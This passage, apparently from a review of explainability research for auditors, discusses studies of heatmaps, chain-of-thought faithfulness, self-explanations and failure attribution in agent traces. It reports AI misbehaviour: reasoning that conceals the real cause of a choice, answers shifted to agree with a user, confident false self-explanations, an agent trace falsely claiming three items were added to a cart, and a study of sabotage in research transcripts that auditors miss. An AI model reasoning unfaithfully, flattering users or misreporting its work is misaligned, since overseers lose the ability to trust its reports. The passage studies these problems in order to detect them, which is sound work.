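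In the first of three tasks, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the classifier had got half of the photographs used wrong. The table gives accuracy over three rounds of training and testing, relative to the group without explanations. A value of 1.10 means 10% more correct answers than that group.

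| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six real methods | 1.06–1.34 | 1.05–1.13 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Real heatmaps helped people on the husky task, which most resembles an audit for a forbidden input. With the best method, people were 84% accurate in the last round, compared with 63% without explanations. None of the methods helped on ImageNet. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, suggests that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Highlighting the snow is enough to reveal that the husky classifier relies on it, but a heatmap that highlights a dog's head doesn't show which feature of the head led to a mistake.

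Fel's thesis also concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people given uninformative maps became worse at predicting the classifier. The published figures only partly support this. Uninformative maps lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on huskies and four on ImageNet, and raised it slightly on leaves. With 30 people in a group, differences of this size could be due to chance. On ImageNet, three of the real methods did worse than the uninformative map.

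Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which methods helped people. But the methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied only faithfulness. They simulated an AI system that classified line charts by a pattern in one stretch of the line, and showed 200 people charts with part of the line highlighted. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped with the stretch the system used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and saw highlights throughout.

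People were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and poorer highlights mainly reduced the number who did. Every group had highlights, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

Some participants in this experiment predicted the system's behavior accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. An auditor could likewise pass a prediction test and still misreport which inputs drive a system. Participants' own ratings were little help in detecting such mistakes, because they were related to accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

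### Language models as readers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as simulated readers. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models study examples of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its outputs for new texts. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of settings with one language model for about $7. They add that simulated readers do not replace studies with real people.

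*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compared 14 language models with the published results of five human studies. It tested whether the models ranked types of explanation in the same order as people had, not whether the models got the same scores. Agreement averaged 0.65 across all the models and studies, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

A simulated reader can get the order right even if its scores are far off. Kenny and colleagues show that this is guaranteed if its errors for two explanations differ by less than the gap between the human averages:

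|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

The ε terms are the model's errors for explanations i and j, and the μ terms are the human averages. Suppose people are 70% accurate with attributions and 60% with importance scores. If a language model's accuracy is 20 points higher than people's with attributions and 25 points higher with importance scores, it gets 90% and 85%, which preserves the order. If the errors are 15 and 28 points instead, it gets 85% and 88%, which reverses the order. Large differences between explanations are therefore safer to study this way than small ones. But researchers can't check the condition without human data or some way to estimate the human gap.

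One of the five comparisons used the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people did best with counterfactual explanations, slightly worse with causal ones and worst with none. Eight of the 14 language models reproduced this order. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, so random ranking would produce about two matches among 14 models. Eight is well above that, although models trained on similar text may not give independent results.

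The human ranking is also uncertain, because the small gap between counterfactual and causal explanations could have been chance. Kenny and colleagues nevertheless treat the ranking as fixed when they calculate their margins of error. A language model that found no difference between the two would score lower, though it might be right about people. The models also did a different task, with anonymous inputs and made-up causal relations, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew about alcohol.

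Agreement was weaker elsewhere. In one study, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. Two of the newest models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, tended to rank the explanations in the opposite order from the professionals. Kenny and colleagues found that language models had trouble interpreting the information in this task and using feedback from earlier attempts. In a text-classification task, language models scored so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement, and the researchers left the task out of the main comparison.

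Poché and colleagues examined this last problem in their 2026 study of automated simulatability. They repeated the *ConSim* tests with texts chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader who ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. But some language models acting as the reader scored above 70% after seeing only a task description and the class names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The same texts presumably misled both the classifier and the language models.

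Adding explanations changed few of the language models' predictions. Three of the four models improved slightly, and the fourth did not. In one test, the classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation linked "dentist" to words about teeth and dentistry, while another listed words about scholarship and professors. The language model scored 71.2% with either explanation. Explanations made more difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

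Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with numbers, the best explanation revealed which number meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked. The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so stronger ones may behave differently. The results also don't prove that the models never used the explanations.

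A simulated reader can show that an explanation contains useful information if it succeeds with the explanation, fails without it, and changes its predictions when the explanation changes. This is not evidence that people would find the same information. GPT-5 was better than the average person at working out which objects switched on a machine, and a capable model may similarly combine five scores correctly when many people would ignore them.

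A simulated reader's result is evidence about people when the same simulated reader has matched human answers on a similar task, with similar explanations, and the human difference was clear. *CoAX* comes closer to this than a general language model because its parameters come from people's answers. But those people were students and online volunteers reading five inputs, and *CoAX* hasn't been tried on auditors. An auditor working on a new display could discard the versions that even simulated readers can't use, then give the rest to a few colleagues. The colleagues should predict outputs without the scores on the screen, on cases where the suspected inputs point to different outputs.

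## The written reasoning and self-explanations of language models

Software computes feature scores by measuring a model from the outside. A language model can also generate its own explanation, either as reasoning before an answer or as a justification afterwards.

Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a language model that reads each application. For the applicant who earns £21,000 and lives in area B, it writes, "Her income is too low for this loan," and then declines her. This sentence is part of a log because the model did write it, and everything the model wrote next, including the decision, could depend on it. The sentence also reads like an explanation, and it may be false, just as the lender's template letter may be. A justification written after the decision can't have influenced it, so the auditor can treat that text only as an explanation.

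Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a clear mismatch between the reason a small language model, Qwen3-8B, gave for a choice and what influenced that choice. A user asked it to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

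Reasoning text can also leave a cause out. Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts, and in 27 of them its reasoning contained nothing about how it would portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote a peaceful portrayal in only 3 of 30 attempts. What the model knew about the real Wilson apparently overrode the request, but readers couldn't have learned this from the reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often reasoning text misleads.

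### Which sentence led to which

One way to test whether people understand reasoning text is to ask them which sentences affected later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this with 80 people. They define dependence by removal. A later target sentence depends on an earlier sentence s if

M(q, T without s) ≉ M(q, T)

Here M is the language model, q is the question, and T is all the reasoning before the target. M(q, T) is the next sentence the model writes after q and T, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The definition doesn't apply to the sentence just before the target, because if that sentence is removed, the model will write it again.

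The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems that both models solved correctly. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and made the models always choose the most likely next word, so that random sampling couldn't affect the result. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out those in between.

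They built 50 multiple-choice questions from the results. Each showed a problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences. Participants had to pick the only one that affected the target. As a hint, they also saw what the model wrote in place of the target when that sentence was missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how far he runs each week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The table paraphrases the reasoning before that sentence.

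| Sentence | What the model wrote | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, 60 metres each | B |
| 3 | It needs the weekly total | |
| 4 | It will break the problem down step by step | C |
| 5 | It will start with the components | D |
| 6 | James does three sprints a session, three times a week | |

The correct answer is C, although option B looks like the obvious one because it contains the 60 metres. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint was 60 metres, presumably because the problem gives the distance, but without C it wrote a sentence that began, "So first, maybe I should find".

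All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the higher scorers earned a bonus. They got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a technical background scored 28% and people without one scored 30%. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer did no better.

Combining people's answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option. In the 28 August 2025 version of the paper, the results section reports that 10 of these 25 popular choices (40%) were correct. The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.

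Participants answered 37.8% of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B's. The difference is statistically significant, but the main analysis allowed only for variation among participants, not among questions. With about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for part of the gap. The Qwen3-32B score is also below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so participants seem to have shared a way of reading the reasoning that the study counted as wrong.

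### What removing a sentence measures

The sprint example suggests what that way of reading might be. Someone who picks B is reasonably looking for the source of the 60 metres, but deleting B changes nothing because the same fact also appears in the problem.

The removal test misses redundant causes, just as changing one input at a time does. Suppose the lender's language model writes that the applicant's income is low and that defaults are common in her area, and either reason alone is enough for it to decline her. Deleting either sentence leaves the decision unchanged. Deleting both might change it, though the model could still get both facts from her application. Testing pairs also takes much longer, since 20 earlier sentences make 190 pairs.

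A sentence can also pass the test without affecting the answer. When option C was missing, the model turned to what it should find first. It may still have reached the 60 metres and the correct total of 540, but the test checks only the next sentence. In the lender's case, deleting "Let me weigh this up" might make the model mention the applicant's area before her income. By the paper's definition, the next sentence would then depend on that phrase, although the model declines her either way.

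Making the model always choose the most likely word adds to this problem. If two possible next sentences are almost equally likely, deleting nearly anything could change which one the model writes. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by running each prompt 30 times with a change and 30 times without it, then comparing how often a behaviour occurs. The definition also leaves out the sentence just before the target, so the test can never identify that sentence as a cause, though it may be the most likely one. In the sprint example, that sentence describes the three sprints in each session, and giving the length of a sprint is a natural next step.

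Levy and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of reasoning text diverges fundamentally from how models use it, and that readers should investigate such text instead of taking it at face value. The advice is sound, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people mostly can't tell which sentence in a solution to an easy maths problem prompted a later one. An auditor of the lender's model needs to know which facts about the applicant determined the decision, and the experiment didn't test whether people can identify facts of that kind.

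### People who read a model's explanations

Counterfactual simulation is closer to the auditor's question because it changes the input. A reader sees the model's explanation and then predicts the model's answer to the changed input, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, set out this method for language models.

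The paper scores explanations on generality and precision. "I decline people who earn less than £26,000" is general because a reader can use it to infer the decision for many other applicants, and it is precise if those inferences are right. "I declined her because of her overall profile" is not general because a reader can infer almost nothing from it about anyone else.

In the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

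A gain of two points could be due to chance, or to seeing the questions a second time, since no group saw them twice without an explanation. Confidence rose much more than accuracy. With the drink-driving app, too, people's ratings of the explanations differed more than their accuracy did.

Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. But sometimes a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

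Reading the explanations improved accuracy far more for language models than for people. Averaged over several models being explained, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker reader and 15 for a stronger one. These readers could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

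### Reasoning compared with feature scores

An auditor might get reasoning text, a justification or a set of feature scores for the same answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared all three, using the language model GPT-5-mini as the reader. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, it saw a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another about the same passage.

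A template turned the part of the passage with the highest feature score into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
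| Top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top-scoring text in smoother prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The scores helped GPT-5-mini much less when another language model rewrote the evidence to make it more fluent than when the evidence was presented in the plain whole-sentence template.

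Reasoning text helped most, partly because the researchers chose two questions about the same passage, so the reasoning about one could contain the answer to the other. In one example, the model's reasoning included the observation, which any careful reader could have made, that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question asked when the Eastern office was founded, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

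Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to a model by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and having it predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. This suggests that about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the task and about a quarter from information about Llama.

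The ranking of explanations may not hold for other tasks. In the January study, justifications helped the language-model readers slightly more than reasoning text did.

### More favourable evidence

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested larger and newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, make two-way judgments about short descriptions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They paired each of 7,000 cases with a second case that differed in at most two features. Five other language models, rather than people, then predicted the first model's judgment of the second case, with and without the explanation it gave for its first judgment.

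They kept the two cases similar because predictions about very different inputs also test knowledge that isn't in the explanation. They cite an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. To predict whether the same model will judge a pea to weigh as much as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention.

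Mayne and colleagues measure the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are 70% accurate without explanations and 80% accurate with them, they gain 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect prediction wasn't possible because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's usual answer to every question would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

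In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, four men would die if a car stayed on course and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who relied on the first explanation would have concluded that gender made no difference.

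In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble describing complicated criteria and aren't mainly hiding social bias. But the same pattern would appear if the models rarely used sex or race in this task, because readers who ignored those features would then be right. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model would mention sex or race if it did use them.

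Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original gain. The models' own explanations were still better in all five families, which the researchers see as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

The small size of this advantage is a concern for auditors. The readers mostly learned how a capable model would approach such a case, which is least useful when a model does something unusual. If the lender's model counted savings against applicants, an explanation by a different model probably wouldn't mention it. The auditor would have to learn it from the small part of the lender's model's explanation that is specific to that model.

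### Training a model to reveal its causes

Developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option, then removed them to see whether the model's answers changed. They rewarded the model for reasoning that let a second language model predict how it would answer once the cue was removed. The model could keep following the professor, provided that its reasoning revealed this.

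Accuracy is a poor measure here. A set of cues that the researchers reserved for testing changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, about 16% of the time on general-knowledge questions. A reader who never suspected a cue would therefore be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead use

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

The detection rate is the share of affected answers that the reader identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaffected answers that the reader attributes to a cue. A reader who never suspects a cue scores zero on both rates.

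Before training, the second model detected 12% of affected answers in a set of logic questions. Training raised this to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. Across four sets of questions, scores rose by 31 to 48 points. In one question, a user described eating her husband's last doughnut and said she thought this was acceptable. The untrained model argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge her behaviour unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her opinion.

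The gains were much smaller, about two percentage points of accuracy, when the researchers altered questions in more varied ways, such as by asking for the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four sets, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, and its reasoning was no more helpful than before. Learning to reveal planted cues also didn't carry over to these questions.

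Cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, remained hard to detect. For another model, Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. An auditor who suspects that a postcode counts against applicants therefore can't assume that a model trained to mention other influences will mention this one.

### Trained explanations and stronger readers

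Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that occurred without planted cues. They had another language model search responses to mostly real user prompts for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a line of code that generates random numbers, 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It did this in 26 of 30 attempts when the code used the names "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

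The researchers used thousands of such findings to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. Five language models of varying ability then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change what the trained model did. Explanations from the untrained models didn't improve these predictions. Explanations from the trained models made the weakest of the five more accurate but the strongest less accurate.

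Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They suggest that these claims misled the strong readers because those readers were capable enough to apply them. The strong readers' accuracy also had further to fall, since they already predicted well from the conversation alone. A researcher who tested the explanations only on a weak simulated reader would have concluded that the training had worked. Nobody has tested whether human auditors would respond more like the weak readers or the strong ones.

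Another test shows that explanations can become more candid without becoming more informative. Researchers asked models why they had given an answer that agreed with the user's stated opinion. In half the cases the opinion had changed the answer, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. Before training, the models almost never mentioned the opinion.

After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. An auditor who starts with even odds that the opinion changed the answer should raise that probability only to 51% after reading such an explanation. For the larger model the rates were 61% and 31%, which would raise the probability to 66%. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model given the same conversations, attributed every answer to the user's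 opinion and was therefore right in half the cases. A human auditor could easily make the same mistake when the input contains an obvious possible cause.

### Using self-explanations in an audit

Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues used short records with a few named features, so a model could explain its judgment by listing the features that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in responses to open-ended prompts, where the cause might be a variable name or the order of a list. The lender's applications resemble the short records, while an AI agent's work is more like the open-ended prompts.

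Even with short records, an auditor should use a self-explanation to decide what to test. A language model may answer differently each time, so the auditor needs to run each version of an application repeatedly. With 30 runs per version and approval rates near 50%, a difference in approval rates of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a language model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate. The auditor should therefore ask for an explanation in every run or in none, and use the same instructions the lender uses for real applicants.

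## Execution traces of AI agents, raw and explained

An AI agent leaves a longer record than a model that makes a single decision. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that the execution traces of software-engineering agents contain the agent's own commentary as well as tool calls and results. Many agents also write a summary at the end.

The commentary and summary in a log are explanations, and they can be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The participant believed the trace's claim that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

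Suppose the lender uses an agent to process applications and approves anyone whose current income is at least £26,000. An applicant earned £21,000 last year but now has a job that pays £28,000. The agent's trace has four steps.

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Planned to take her income from last year's tax return |
| 2 | Looked up the return and found £21,000 |
| 3 | Compared £21,000 with the £26,000 limit and drafted a refusal |
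| 4 | Checked the draft against her latest payslip, found a mismatch and stopped with an error |

### Several causes for one failure

The error message appears at step 4, but that check only exposed the fault. Step 3 compared the two numbers correctly, but one was out of date. Most readers would probably blame the plan in step 1. Others might blame step 3 if they think the agent should have noticed the new job on her application form, or step 4 if they expect a final check to fix what it finds.

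Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a similar example, in which one planning error lies behind four visible defects, and uses a counterfactual test to tell the cause from its symptoms. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wrote such a test as a formula for systems in which several agents take turns. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

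Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τ^(i,t) is the run with that mistake corrected, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 of the lender's trace all pass this test. A better plan, a closer look at the form, or a check that recalculated with the payslip would each have led to an approval. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, which here is the plan. This rule gives a single answer, but it is a convention and doesn't show that the later steps made no difference.

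The definition also lets the steps after t change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would make harmless mistakes decisive. Suppose the agent had misspelled the applicant's name in a note before step 1, with no effect. If someone corrects the note and also makes every later step correct, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error. To avoid this, the auditor has to correct one step and then let the agent continue by itself.

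Similar symptoms can also have different causes. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes two runs that got stuck in loops. In one, the planning agent kept sending the web-browsing agent back to a search that had already failed. In the other, the planning agent noticed the problem and repeated the correct instructions, but the web-browsing agent again failed to follow them. A reader who saw only the loop couldn't tell which agent to fix.

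When a long run fails, the failure may have no single cause. *DoVer* (2025) describes a failed session that contained four separate attempts at the task. Each attempt can go wrong for a different reason, so it makes little sense to ask which one step caused the failure.

### How far experts agree

Zhang and colleagues had three experts on AI agents find the decisive step in 184 failure logs. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per log in total. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own answers as uncertain. They then voted on each other's uncertain cases and discussed the remaining disagreements until everyone agreed, so the published answers don't show where they originally differed. The experts also identified the decisive steps by reading the logs, even though a decisive step is defined by what would happen if someone corrected it.

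At the time, language models did much worse than the experts. The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o identified the agreed agent in 53.5% of cases and the agreed step in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step in about 12% of cases.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these low scores came largely from accepting only one right answer. Three experts independently reviewed every step of 289 logs. For each step they blamed, they wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. The experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

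In their main example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable, so the first blames a step that the second considers reasonable. Both may agree on what happened and still disagree about how to do the task correctly. Some of the 60% may be mistakes, though In and colleagues had screened the experts with interviews and test cases. Each expert could also blame several steps, so two could agree on the main cause and differ on a minor one.

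Across repeated samples, the language models tested by In and colleagues named many of the steps that the experts had blamed. A model that names more steps has more chances to match at least one expert, so this result doesn't show that its first answer would be reliable.

### Joshi's comparison

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested whether explanations help people find the cause of a failure. Joshi ran a GPT-4 coding agent 87 times on programming problems and collected 32 failures. A second program sorted each failure into a category and wrote a report on it. Each report contained a diagram of the run, a statement of the root cause and how it led to the failure, and suggested fixes.

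The participants were ten software developers with up to five years' experience and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product management and design. Each person saw three failures: one as a raw trace, one as a raw trace with an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice, and one as a structured report. The table shows how accurately they identified the root cause and how many minutes they took.

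| Material | Technical accuracy | Technical time | Non-technical accuracy | Non-technical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% | 8.4 | 18% | 12.8 |
| Raw trace and general model's explanation | 68% | 5.2 | 52% | 7.1 |
| Structured report | 89% | 3.0 | 76% | 4.2 |

These are large differences, but each percentage comes from only ten people who each looked at one failure. If Joshi had marked each answer right or wrong, ten answers could produce only multiples of 10%, and a score near 42% would have a standard deviation of about 50 points, not the 15 he reports. The scores must come from a finer scale, such as partial credit, which the paper doesn't describe. It also doesn't say whether each failure appeared equally often in all three formats, so the people who read raw traces may have had harder failures. Joshi is the paper's only author and built the system that did best.

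A more basic problem is that the report states the root cause, so someone could copy that sentence and get the answer right without understanding the run, much as people in the *CoAX* experiment could read the AI's output off the attributions. A better test would be to take the report away and ask people what the agent would have done if one step had been different. Another would be to give some people only the one-sentence diagnosis. If they also scored 89%, the diagram and the rest of the text would have added nothing to the score.

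The categories raise doubts about what counted as a cause. Joshi put 18 of the 32 failures under "Exceeded iteration limit without progress", which describes how a run ended, like the error at step 4 of the lender's trace. Joshi set the limit as low as one or two iterations in some runs, and notes that such limits stopped agents whose initial approach was sound. In other runs the agent may have used up its attempts because it misunderstood the problem. A reader of the raw trace who said so could have lost marks for giving a deeper cause than the official one. The paper also counts one planning failure in its table but later says that 43.8% of failures were planning failures.

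### When the report is wrong

Joshi's classifier chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures, or 81% (the paper gives 82.1%). A reader who always repeated the report's category would score the same 81% across all the failures. The technical participants scored 89%, so they may have corrected some of the reports' errors. But the failures they saw may have been ones that the reports got right, and with ten people the gap could easily be chance. Joshi didn't test how people responded to reports known to be wrong.

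An auditor who repeats the reported diagnosis for all 32 failures would get 26 right, compared with about 13 for someone who reads raw traces with 42% accuracy. But on the six failures that the classifier got wrong, the auditor would get none right, while the reader of raw traces might get two or three, or fewer if those cases are unusually hard.

Joshi found that the classifier typically went wrong when an agent had failed in more than one way. It sometimes assigned one dominant category and omitted the others. An auditor who relied on its reports could repeatedly miss the other causes of failure.

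The classifier's confidence can help identify some of its errors. It correctly classified 19 of the 21 failures where it was most confident, but only 7 of the other 11. An auditor with access to the raw traces could read those 11, about a third of the cases, and might catch four of the six errors. Joshi lists the raw trace among the materials for people who got a general model's explanation, but not for those who got the structured report, so people in the second group may have had nothing to check the report against.

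Technical participants' average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the report, compared with 3.2 with the raw trace. Readers will confidently repeat a wrong report's mistakes if they find it equally convincing.

### Clearer displays that don't name the cause

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether structure itself helps. Their system, VibeTrace, shows an agent's steps as a diagram, with errors in red. They gave 20 people who had used coding agents ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real trace. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. One group saw five of the traces in VibeTrace and the other five as ordinary terminal output, and a second group saw each trace in the opposite format.

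People answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% with the terminal output, taking 100 seconds. Each trace appeared in both formats, so harder traces can't explain the difference. But the team that built VibeTrace also chose the excerpts and wrote the questions. A cause is also easier to recognise in a list of options than to find unaided, and the overall score combines questions about causes with questions about what happened.

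A red mark shows that an error occurred at a step, but the error may not have affected the outcome. One VibeTrace user opened a red step and found that a search tool had rejected a request because of a rate limit. The searches that followed worked normally, so an auditor who counted red marks would have blamed the wrong thing.

Joshi's participants knew that the agent had failed, but an auditor often has to work out whether it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent's results for eight web-research tasks, and half of the results were wrong. Each person had the agent's ordinary trace for all eight tasks and, for four of them, also a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

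Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the checklist, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The checklist helped them reject wrong results faster, but not more often. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the checklist.

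The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. A false statement may be easier to believe when it is displayed more clearly.

In an earlier study of 12 people by the same team, participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with an early version of the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive. But several people said they accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable. By contrast, 18 of Joshi's 20 participants praised the flow diagrams. A diagram may help people locate a failure they already know about, but it may also reassure them when they haven't noticed a failure.

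Larger studies also found that people miss errors. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing these mistakes, and some misinterpreted evidence that something was wrong. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 104 audits of research transcripts. People separated faulty from sound work little better than chance (AUROC 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing) and at least partly identified the specific fault in about a quarter of opportunities.

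### Reviewing a record step by step

An older approach, the after-action review, changes how people read the record without changing the explanation. The US Army devised it to assess soldiers' training. Reviewers compare what should have happened with what did, then ask why and what to change. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted it for AI agents and tested it on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class.

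Participants in two groups watched an agent lose a strategy game and saw the same diagram of the moves and outcomes it had predicted. The diagram contained ten errors. In one, the agent expected two new fighters from a building that could produce only one per round. Both groups described what the agent had just done. The review group also had to say why they thought it had done so, say what they would change, and finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

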